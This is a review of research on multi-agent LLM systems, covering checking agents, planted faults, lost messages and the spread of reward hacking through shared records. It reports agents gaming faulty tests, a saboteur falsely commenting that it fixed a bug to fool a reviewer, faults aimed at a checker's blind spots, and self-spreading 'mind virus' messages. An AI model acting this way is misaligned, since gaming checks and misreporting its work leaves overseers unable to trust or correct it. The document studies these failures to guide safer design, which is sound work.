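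Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) take a more cautious position in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*. They find parallels between companies and agent systems, but also differences that affect what a designer can borrow. Contracts and the balance of risk and reward shape employees' goals, while a reward function set by developers shapes those of agents. Directors oversee a company, while the platform's builder oversees the agents. Agents also struggle to keep to their assigned roles over a long conversation, a problem that standard theories of organization do not address.

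Xian and colleagues therefore judge an organizational principle by results. They call a principle *H* constructive if

𝔼[*R*(*S*; *H*)] > 𝔼[*R*(*S*; *H*₀)],

where *S* is the agent system, *R* measures its performance, *H*₀ is the principle it would otherwise follow, and 𝔼 is the average over a chosen set of tasks. A principle can pass this test for one set of tasks and fail it for another.

Tambe, Gao and colleagues ran tests like these in *Managing the Machine*, on small teams using models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Hierarchy helped with complex tasks and flat teams did better on creative ones, as the researchers had predicted from organization theory. Flat teams were also better at judging the commercial potential of scientific discoveries. The models are old, but the results suggest that at least some lessons from companies transfer to AI teams.

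### Motives, attention and divided information

The lessons from human organizations that transfer worst to AI agents are those that depend on human feelings or careers. Freeland's case for giving General Motors' division managers a say in planning, for example, depends on their resentment at being left out. A firm also can't rely on the fear of dismissal to make an AI agent careful.

Agents can nevertheless acquire something like a motive from their instructions. If a firm tells a lead agent to make the payroll software as good as possible, that agent has a reason to ask for more computing power than it needs, much as Williamson expected of ambitious division managers. The consultancy agents that stopped emailing objectors could not be promoted, but they had subtasks to finish. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that models can fail to help one another even when they lose nothing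 by helping, and that more capable models are not reliably more cooperative. It proposes small incentives as one remedy. A central office therefore still has reason to check a division's requests, even if no agent is selfish in the human sense.

Lessons about limited attention transfer much better. Du Pont's executives had too many decisions to make, and an orchestrator can have the same problem. Suppose it can check 60 reports an hour and its 100 workers each produce one an hour, so it misses 40% of them. If a new model makes every agent 100 times as fast, the workers produce 10,000 reports an hour and the orchestrator checks 6,000, so it still misses 40%. But a person who still reads 60 reports an hour goes from seeing 60% of them to seeing 0.6%.

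The same is true of lessons about divided information, which McEntire supports with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let *X* be the client's original request, *Y* a manager's summary of it and *Z* the work of an agent that sees only the summary. Then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The finished work cannot reflect more of the request than the summary did. By McEntire's estimate, the hierarchy lost about 74% of the original specification and the single agent only 14%.

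The theorem applies only if the later agent cannot consult the original, so it does not make such losses inevitable. A reviewer that reads the client's request can restore a constraint that the manager left out. Consulting the original is easier for agents than for people because a computer can send the full request to a thousand agents instantly, though each agent still has to attend to it.

Copying agents makes independent checks less effective. In the earlier example, two reviewers that each wrongly approve 10% of harmful actions together let through only 1%, because they judge independently. If they are copies that give the same verdict for the same reason half the time, and judge independently otherwise, they let through 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%. Colleagues in a company also share blind spots, but few are as alike as two copies of a model. Copying also has an advantage. Xian and colleagues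 note that companies become less efficient as they grow partly because they cannot replicate good managers. A firm that finds a good lead agent can use it in all ten divisions, although its mistakes will be repeated in all ten.

Controls on records hardly depend on motives. Leeson hid his losses deliberately, and the pipeline that passed zero tests out of zero may have just followed its instructions badly, but a separate auditor with its own tests could have exposed both. Asking the agents how they did would be a poor substitute. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) includes answers from one flat team in which all three agents gave 5 to every question about their own and the team's performance.

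A developer can also run the same team of agents on the same job many times and change only one rule, which General Motors could never do. This is the practical way to apply Xian and colleagues' test, but ten runs give a 30-point margin of error, and reducing that to 10 points would take roughly a hundred runs of each arrangement.

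## Whether a checking agent stops errors

Shen and colleagues found that the shape of a team made little difference, but they did not vary whether any agent could veto a bad proposal. Other researchers have tested checking more directly, mostly by planting faults in agent systems and measuring how much performance drops. Their results seem to conflict. Hierarchical teams coped best with a faulty agent in one experiment, but in another they completed only 3.2% of their tasks after a fault, while flat teams completed 53.0%. A third experiment is the source of a popular claim that independent agents multiply errors 17-fold and that a central orchestrator reduces this to about fourfold.

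Differences in what the checking agent could see and in what the researchers broke explain most of the conflict between the experiments.

### One faulty agent in a small team

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines six existing agent systems, two for each of three structures. In the linear systems, each agent passes its work to the next, for example from an analyst to a coder to a tester. In the flat systems, agents send work back and forth, and none supervises the others. In the hierarchical systems, some agents discuss the problem and another reviews what they produce. One of these systems has two debaters and a judge.

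The researchers made one agent faulty at a time, in one of two ways. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes while appearing to do its job, or intercepted its messages and corrupted a fifth of the lines or sentences. The other agents did not know. The teams wrote short programs, solved trick arithmetic problems, translated Chinese sentences and judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Averaged over these tasks, both kinds of fault and two models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o), the scores out of 100 were:

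| Structure | No fault | One faulty agent | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 61.4 | 37.7 | 23.7 |
| Flat | 60.9 | 50.4 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 60.4 | 54.9 | 5.5 |

The paper's summary gives the losses as percentages, but they are points on the 100-point scale. The hierarchical teams lost about 9% of their original score and the linear teams about 39%.

Huang and colleagues think the hierarchical teams did well because the agent at the top always saw several versions of the same answer. When two debaters disagree, for example, the judge can tell that at least one of them is wrong. The tester at the end of a linear system sees only one program, which may contain an error without looking odd.

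When one agent had sabotaged instructions, linear teams scored lower with the better model: 30.1 with GPT-4o, compared with 38.2 with GPT-3.5. Without sabotage, GPT-4o did much better. The sabotaged GPT-3.5 agents tended to lose track of their instructions and fix their errors when other agents prompted them to, while GPT-4o was better at following instructions, even sabotaged ones.

Both models are now several generations old, and the six systems differed in their number of agents (two to five), roles and instructions as well as in structure. The researchers also ran a more controlled comparison on the arithmetic task, using two systems with four agents each. In one system a leader coordinated three workers, while in the other all four agents exchanged answers. Depending on the kind of fault, accuracy fell from 36% to 30% or 28% with a leader, and from 28% to 20% or 16% without one. This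 is weak evidence that a leader limits the damage, because there were only 50 questions, and the system with a leader lost three or four correct answers while the other lost four or six.

The evidence that checks matter is stronger. Huang and colleagues added two checks to a linear team of programming agents whose score had fallen from 76.2 to 43.3, without changing the team's structure. They told each agent to challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector that read every message and rewrote suspicious ones. The score rose to 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss.

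However, the instructions for these checks gave the agents a lot of help. They warned of "vicious" agents, and the instruction to challenge messages stated as fact that one was present. A developer can give the same warning, and in this test it did no harm when there was no fault (the score was 76.8). But an agent that has received the warning many times without encountering a saboteur might become less alert.

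A check can detect only the kinds of error it tests for. The same team of programmers used a compiler, which rejects code with broken grammar. Planted grammatical errors lowered the score only slightly, from 76.2 to 75.6, while planted errors of meaning, such as a loop that starts at the wrong number, lowered it to 40.9.

### Where the factor of 17 comes from

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with teams using the four message patterns described earlier, without planting any faults. They tested 260 configurations across six sets of tasks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most teams had three workers, plus an orchestrator if the pattern required one. Every arrangement had the same limit on total text, so the more text agents used to coordinate, the less they had for the task.

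In a January 2026 post for Google Research, Kim and colleagues defined error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. They reported 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized teams, and InfoQ (2026) and other outlets repeated the first figure. That figure cannot mean that a team of independent agents fails 17 times as often as one agent, though a reader could easily take it that way. The single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have failed less than twice as often.

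The revised paper separates two measures. The trace-level figure is an estimate of how errors compound while the agents work, which the researchers derived from the text in the execution records. The task-level figure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

*A* = *E*(team) / *E*(single agent).

Kim and colleagues put the task-level figure at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in their results imply a similar ratio for independent agents and a ratio close to 1 for every other team:

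| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Average success | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The decentralized teams succeeded slightly more often than the centralized ones, although their trace-level amplification was nearly twice as high. When the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, this amplification did not significantly predict performance, so it is a weak indicator of how much damage reaches the user.

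The comparison of designs is also unfair to independent agents, because the aggregator never checked their answers against each other. If three agents independently answer the same question, even a simple majority vote can remove many errors. The poor result for independent agents shows that skipping this check does harm, but the check doesn't have to be done by a central agent.

Checking did catch some mistakes. Factual errors fell by 22.7% on average in teams where the members or an orchestrator checked the work, and rose by 4.6% in independent teams. Orchestrators were best at noticing omissions. A single agent left out information it needed in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams. Numerical errors fell less, from between 20.9% and 24.1% with a single agent to 18.3% in centralized teams. An orchestrator comparing three reports may notice that one leaves out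 a company's debts, but it has to redo a calculation to find an error in it.

These gains did not raise the overall success rate because coordination also did harm. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and a centralized team 28.2%. The team split simple jobs into unnecessary subtasks, such as having one agent check an inventory that all of them could see. On financial analysis, which divides naturally into separate subtasks, the centralized team scored 63.1% and the single agent 34.9%. Decentralized teams scored 60.9% on the same tasks, so most of that gain did not require an orchestrator either.

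On a web research test, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers (42% against 37% with Anthropic's models). This suggests that a good checker does not make up for poor work. It is not a reason to abandon the advice to put the strongest model at the top, because the differences were only two to five points on 100 questions and Cursor had good results with the opposite arrangement.

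### When the message is at fault

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with the messages between agents without changing the agents themselves. In more than 29,000 runs, they dropped or delayed messages, or made their contents outdated, incomplete or false. The 100 tasks included online shopping, website administration, software repair and office work, and the agents ran on three models.

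The researchers compared three workflows:

- Sequential: a planner briefs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
- Hierarchical: a supervisor gives the task to one worker, then checks the worker's evidence and decides.
- Flat: the sequential workflow with one addition, a direct route that carries the worker's evidence to the deciding agent.

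After a fault, the flat workflow completed 53.0% of tasks, the sequential one 3.3% and the hierarchical one 3.2%. The supervisor probably did not cause the hierarchical workflow's low completion rate, because the sequential workflow had no supervisor and did just as badly.

The flat workflow did better because its spare route carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. In the main set of runs, five of the six kinds of fault struck the handoff of evidence from the worker, where the spare route begins. The flat workflow's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential workflow's when the message vanished at that point, and 42.3 points higher when the message arrived with false contents. When the fault struck before the routes divided, the difference was less than 0.7 points.

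The size of the advantage therefore depends on which faults the researchers chose. In another set of runs, only two of the five faults affected the handoff. If each fault counts equally, the average advantage there is about (66.5 + 42.3)/5, or 22 points, compared with 50 in the main set. The scoring also widened the gap, because in some tasks a correct answer counted as a failure if it arrived without the required evidence.

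A supervisor with two routes to its worker would presumably have gained much of the same benefit, but Zhou and colleagues did not test one. They found that switching to the flat workflow rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed runs, whereas switching models rescued at most 4.5%. This counts against the view that structure matters less than the models, at least for lost messages, because even an excellent model cannot use evidence it never receives.

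### Bad evidence that looks complete

The verifiers in these workflows often failed to catch errors. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% produced no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The rate was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and the rest was readable. In one such run, the verifier accepted a message that arrived without three required pieces of evidence.

None of the failures from messages lost at the handoff was silent, so the orchestrator of a large system is likely to notice when a worker stops reporting, but much less likely to notice when a report is missing a paragraph.

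The spare route barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. Since the flat workflow removed most of the other failures, silent ones made up more than half of those that remained. In a smaller test, every flat run ended in success, but an agent had accepted wrong evidence in 97.2% of them. A developer who looked only at the results would have thought the verifier was working.

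Zhou and colleagues also tried two kinds of protection. The first resends lost messages and ignores duplicates. The second checks the evidence and fetches it again if something is missing or inconsistent. Of 106 failures, the first rescued 72 and the second rescued the other 34, with no overlap. Resending a message doesn't correct wrong contents, and the contents of a message that never arrives can't be checked.

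Fetching evidence again works only if the new copy comes through a reliable route. In the sequential workflow, protection rescued all 18 test runs when the researchers corrupted only the first handoff, but none when they also corrupted the replacement. Asking the forecasting agent in the manufacturing example to repeat its figure would likewise produce "105K" again.

Sometimes an agent fetches new evidence even though nobody planned for it to. In the website administration tasks, the worker read pages in a loop. In 110 runs with one of the models, the researchers removed the result of one reading. The workflow later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs received no further table, and all of them failed.

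### Three meanings of hierarchy

The three research teams used similar words for quite different wiring:

| Study | "Hierarchical" or "centralized" | "Flat" or "decentralized" | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Agents discuss an answer and another agent reviews it | Two agents take turns, or one model plays several roles | One agent made errors |
| Kim and colleagues | An orchestrator splits a job among three workers | Three agents debate the job | Only the agents' ordinary mistakes |
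| Zhou and colleagues | A supervisor checks one worker | A chain of four agents with a spare route | Messages went missing or changed |

A plausible explanation for the differing results is that a checker helps when it sees several independent versions of the same work, and a single path does harm when messages on it are lost. The judge in the debate had at least two versions, while the supervisor in the message experiment had only one version and one path.

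This also fits the disappointing results for orchestrators in Kim and colleagues' experiments. On a financial question, one worker might read the news, another might read the company's filings, and a third might look at its operations. The orchestrator then combines three parts of an answer, with only one version of each. It can notice a gap or a contradiction, but it has little to check a wrong figure against.

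Most large agent systems split work in the same way so that a thousand agents can finish sooner than one. Doing every part twice would roughly double the cost. A checker can instead use its own test. In the Fermat run, Lean could reject a faulty step without a second attempt to compare it with, and a compiler can do the same for syntax errors. A second version is more necessary for work that software cannot test, such as a forecast or a proposal.

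The explanation still needs a proper test, because none of the three research teams varied both the number of versions the reviewer sees and the number of routes the work travels by. Researchers could build agent teams with one or three versions and one or two routes, then plant faulty workers in some runs and drop messages in others. If the explanation is right, extra versions should help mainly against faulty workers, and extra routes mainly against lost messages.

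The explanation leaves out the ability to send work back, which another experiment suggests is important. A checker that finds an error but cannot return the work can only pass the error on or stop the job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes MAS-FIRE, an experiment in which Jia and colleagues planted faults in three kinds of system. Systems with a feedback loop neutralized more than 40% of the faults that made a linear pipeline collapse. Stronger models were not always more robust.

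The spare route in the flat workflow bypasses the verifier. This helps when the worker is sound and the message is lost, but it also lets a faulty worker send unchecked evidence to the deciding agent, a drawback the message experiment could not reveal. A safer design would send the evidence to two verifiers by separate routes.

### Ten workers and a hub

A simple model shows how much a checker can be worth. Suppose a job has ten parts, each done by a different worker, and each worker makes an error 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error in the job is

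1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%.

Now suppose that every part goes through a hub that catches and corrects 75% of errors. Each part then has only a 0.5% chance of containing an error when it leaves the hub, and the chance of at least one error in the job is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9%.

The 75% is an assumption, and perhaps a generous one. Treating the fall in trace-level amplification from 17.2 to 4.4 as the share of errors removed would give about the same figure. If the hub instead removed 22.7% of errors, the average reduction in factual errors that Kim and colleagues found, the chance of at least one error would fall only to 14.4%.

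The model assumes that the hub itself never fails. Suppose that it has a probability *h* of spoiling the whole job, by losing a result or garbling the final report. The chance of a bad job becomes

1 − (1 − *h*) × 0.951.

When *h* is 2%, the result is 6.8%, still much better than without a hub. Once *h* passes about 14%, the job is safer without the hub.

This helps explain why the experiments with planted faults reached different results. In the main comparison by Huang and colleagues, every run had a faulty worker and a sound agent at the top, so *h* was zero. In the faulted runs by Zhou and colleagues, something always went wrong with a message, usually on the only path to the decision, so *h* was close to one for the sequential and hierarchical workflows. Neither experiment measured how often workers err or messages disappear in ordinary use. A company would need both rates from its own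 records to know whether a hub is worth having.

The workers' errors may not be independent either, especially if all ten run on one model. If they always went wrong together, the chance of any error would fall from 18.3% to 2%, but in that 2% of jobs every part would be wrong. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives limits on how far a second approval can suppress errors, and the derivation has to allow for correlation between errors.

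The model also omits false alarms. If the hub rejects 5% of sound work, it will send back an average of 0.49 sound parts and 0.15 faulty ones per job, so about three in four rejections will be mistakes. Workers will waste effort on the sound parts and may introduce new errors while trying to fix them.

With a thousand workers and the same hub, the chance of at least one error rises to 99.3%. The hub still reduces the average number of errors from 20 to 5, which helps if each error does only a little harm. If a single error ruins the job, the hub would have to catch 99.75% of errors to bring the risk back down to 4.9%. An agent that reads reports is unlikely to be that reliable, though a program like Lean may be.

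Finally, the model treats all workers alike, but an error in the plan can mislead everyone who follows it, and a hub that checks each part against a bad plan will approve the parts that follow it. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of a faulty planner on their arithmetic problems by making a second agent faulty in a team whose problem-solver was already faulty. When the faults came from sabotaged instructions, the team scored 16% with only the solver faulty and 14% with the critic faulty too. With the planner as the second faulty agent, it scored 2%, or one correct answer out of 50.

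### Faults that aim for the gap

None of these experiments tested a component that was trying to get past the check. Kim and colleagues studied ordinary mistakes, and Zhou and colleagues planted faults like those of an unreliable network, which are not aimed at the messages that a verifier is worst at judging.

The sabotaged agents came closer, because the instructions for creating them mentioned guards who would be watching and called for errors that would be hard to identify. But the agents did not know what the judge looked for, and nothing encouraged them to learn from a rejection and try something else. They also tried only to give wrong answers. An agent that wanted to keep a hidden copy of a password could do all its visible work correctly, and the judge would have no reason to object.

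Even these limited saboteurs sometimes succeeded easily. In one example, a reviewing agent found a bug in a line of code and asked for a correction. The coder left the line unchanged but added a comment saying it had fixed the bug, and the reviewer approved the code. Huang and colleagues found that such comments could mislead all six systems. Current models may be harder to fool this way, but a checker that relies on a worker's description of its work will always be vulnerable to some version of this trick.

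A saboteur can also benefit from planting fewer errors and choosing them carefully. When the researchers corrupted one message in five, increasing the share of bad lines in each corrupted message from 40% to 60% did no further damage on average, and scores rose in three of the six systems. The errors had become so obvious that other agents asked for corrections.

A misaligned worker could learn which quarter of errors the hub misses and make only those, so the 4.9% in the ten-worker model is not a reliable estimate of the risk from such a worker.

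In a more demanding experiment, researchers would tell the saboteur how the checker works, show it each verdict and reward it for faults that get through. The checker would not know whether a saboteur was present, and in most runs there would be none. The researchers could also make the checker the saboteur. The systems would have to be much larger than the teams in the three studies, which all had fewer than a dozen agents. In a large system, a rejected fault can still do harm, because agents that see a reviewer reject a cheat may copy it.

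## Whether bad behaviour spreads between agents that share work

A reviewer can reject bad work and still leave it where other agents will read it. Agents reuse one another's work in every structure described so far, so it matters whether they also pick up one another's bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Vaid wrote down the design and predictions for each experiment before running it.

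### A test that honest code cannot pass

The habit was reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, and one of the tests had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs. An agent that could not finish the task honestly was supposed to stop and explain why. It cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

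Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. The system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, so it accepted the cheats and rejected the honest work. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

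Some of that gap could come from the problems themselves, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will probably tempt its teammates. Vaid dealt with this by planting cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra, and from 44% to 96% with gpt-5.6-luna, which ran four-fifths of the agents in the study. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat.

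The 44% cheating rate is surprising because those agents had not seen anyone cheat. Vaid traced most of it to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. A firm that puts such a sentence in the instructions for all ten of its divisions could therefore see cheating in every division, even if the divisions have no contact with each other.

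### Labels and warnings

Agents copied a cheat less often when the record showed that it had been penalized, but most still copied it. When agents could see an accepted cheat, 96% of them cheated. That fell to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check. It caught all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) also cheated. That rate is far higher than the 7% for lone agents, but about the same as the 33% for team agents in their first round, when the record was empty. If the workers had similar instructions, seeing the rejected cheats may have done little to increase cheating. The audit experiment is better evidence that disapproval gives only partial protection.

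A cheat in the shared record can show an agent both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. The effect of the label suggests that permission matters, and some agents cited the earlier acceptance as their reason. The method must matter too, because every honest program in the record fails the test and only the cheat passes. Even a rejected cheat shows agents how to pass, so the obvious remedy is to keep rejected code out of the record, but Vaid did not test that.

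Warnings worked better here than objections did in the simulated consultancy, where agents ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns. In teams where one agent had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when given no warning, compared with 12 after one warning in the team chat and 2 after two. A single warning was much less effective once the cheat had been accepted, with 82% of agents copying an accepted cheat and 20% copying an unlabelled one. Placement also mattered, since a note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect.

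A shared record should therefore mark work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see, as Vaid recommends. Cursor's hidden tests for its database program meet this condition. Honest agents also need a way to reach the team before the work is accepted.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Nothing in the record was labelled as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they did, it reached only 12%.

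Vaid compared clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, as they would be inside a division, with networks whose links were shuffled at random. Cheating reached 26% of agents in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones. This is the direction Simon's argument about walls and partitions predicts, but the experiment had little statistical power, so it is weak evidence that divisions limit the spread of cheating.

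The small difference between the clustered and random networks also suggests that not all the cheating started with the planted agent. In four rounds, a cheat that moves one step per round can reach at most 60 of the other 255 agents in a clustered network, but nearly all of them in a random one. If the planted agent had been the only source, clustering should have contained the cheating much better. Also, only about six agents in each network (2%) could see the planted cheat in the first round, yet 11% cheated.

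Many agents evidently found the cheat on their own. Vaid's follow-up suggests that one reason was seeing honest teammates fail. When the record showed that six honest teammates had failed the test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. If all divisions use the same faulty test, cheating can start separately in each one, and isolating them from each other cannot stop it.

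Whether agents in the networks followed the rule also depended heavily on the task. Vaid used two programming problems, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

### Restarting the agents

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on later work. On a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be chance. Restarting agents between jobs therefore looks like a simple way to stop cheating from carrying over, provided that the restarted agent does not go back to a record full of cheats.

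Notes are less safe when they contain text designed to spread. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed messages that persuade an agent to adopt a goal and pass it on, by repeatedly altering the messages and keeping those that spread best. In one experiment, agents met in pairs and forgot each conversation afterwards, keeping only their files. Some messages survived ten handovers because each agent that received them wrote them into its files. The content often changed along the way, and a message could lose its original goal but still lead agents to pass something on.

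In a team of six coding agents, these messages spread poorly when the first agent could reach the others only through one intermediary, the position a division's lead holds. Harmful goals spread less than harmless ones, and a brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. But Papadopoulos and colleagues bred most of the team messages for groups in which all the agents could talk to each other, and messages bred to pass through a lead might spread better.

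Removing the agent that started the bad behaviour may not stop it in the others. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had panels of four agents score job applicants over five rounds, with each agent seeing the others' assessments. For two rounds, the researchers instructed one agent to favour stereotypical candidates. The other agents' scores shifted the same way and stayed biased after the researchers withdrew the instructions. A firm that finds a bad agent in one division should therefore restart the whole division and check its files and recent decisions.

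### When copying grows and when it dies out

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models with a grader that the models could fool, then showed the resulting programs to other models. The cheats that arose in training spread through code, shared memory and written plans, so an agent could pick one up from a planner that had written no code.

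They also worked out when copying feeds on itself. Suppose each coder sees *k* passing programs by earlier coders. Let θ be the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them contains a cheat, and *u* the chance that it writes a passing program when none does. While cheats are rare, each round multiplies their share of the passing programs by

*R* = *k*θ/*u*.

If coders see five programs and θ is 10%, then *R* is 0.63 on easy tasks where *u* is 80%, and the cheats die out. On hard tasks where *u* is 40%, *R* is 1.25 and the cheats multiply because there are fewer honest programs to dilute them. In the experiments, cheats generally became less common across the full set of tasks, but with several models they persisted on the hard ones. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they became more common after the original cheater had left, and the comments justifying them became more persuasive.

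Vaid's problems are an extreme case, because no honest program can pass the faulty test, so there are no honest successes to dilute the cheats. Rates like 94% are therefore close to the worst that a shared record can produce. Most real tests are sound, and agents in a large system would usually have honest successes to copy.

In a central hierarchy, an orchestrator can spread cheating without cheating itself, by giving more work to the agent with the best scores. Hu and colleagues asked orchestrators to choose among four coders based on their past work and test results, and several chose the cheating coder more often than an otherwise identical honest one. Separate verifiers blocked most of the cheats but also rejected some honest programs. They did worse when they could see that a program had passed the tests, so a verifier should judge the code before it sees the score.

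Cheating rates varied widely between models. After seeing ten programs from one of the cheating agents, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85% of the time, Claude Opus 5 17% and GPT-5.5 less than 1%. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the Claude model was the honest one, although the two studies tested different versions. First attempts can also understate how often a model cheats. When GPT-5.5 failed and received the test results, it then cheated in up to 30% of those cases, depending on which agent's programs it had seen. Developers therefore have to test the particular model on the particular kind of work, over several attempts.

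### Failing together without contact

Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that talk one another into an error from agents that make the same error because they run on similar models. Isolating agents helps with the first problem but not the second, which is a common-cause failure. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment itself may be correlated across copies of a model. In the July 2026 incident, agents also passed goals to one another, so both problems can occur at once.

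Shared errors weaken the case for a second reviewer, as the earlier example of two copied reviewers showed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. For two reviewers with the same error rate *p*, the chance that both approve a harmful action is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With *p* = 10% and ρ = 0.5, this is 1% + 4.5%, which gives the 5.5% of that example.

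Using models from different developers reduces ρ, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate, which gives reason to expect the problem to grow as models improve. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Three forecasting agents built on models from three companies might well all have ordered too much material.

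Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of votes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The questions were ones on which people often disagree, and "wrong" meant differing from most of 100 human annotators, so the models may share more errors here than on questions with clear answers.

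Clear answers do not remove the problem, though. On questions about Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). In both studies a majority vote was little or no better than the best single model:

| Task | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set (9 models) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
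| Sentence pairs, second set (9 models) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (9 models) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law (15 models) | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since a firm may not know in advance which model will be best. A veto also makes better use of diversity than a vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, so an error would seldom have gone unchallenged. But a veto produces many objections. In the first row of the table, Kohli's judges all gave the same answer to only 319 of 1,000 questions. A firm that required unanimity would have had to review the other 681, and about 29 of the 319 agreed answers were still wrong.

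Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2%. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Even so, a developer who measures how often two reviewers fail together and extrapolates to ten will probably underestimate how often all ten fail together.

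### Teams that mix models

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends using different models and instructions when agents have to reach a consensus. Tests of this advice have been disappointing. Gorbett and colleagues compared how pairs of open models judged true and false statements, inferring the judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when the researchers used another method to read the activity.

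If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions, the formula implies that cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each reviewer's miss rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers that share to 2.0%. A firm should therefore not replace a good reviewer with a worse one just because it comes from another company.

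Ganesh and colleagues tested mixed teams on complete tasks. In their coding teams, four reviewers repeatedly criticized one agent's program, which cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But certain kinds of flaw became more common in the programs that the reviewers approved. Teams from several model families missed the same kinds of flaw, even when the programming agent and its reviewers ran on different families. A biased hiring agent also influenced teammates that ran on other models. The study used only open models, so the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

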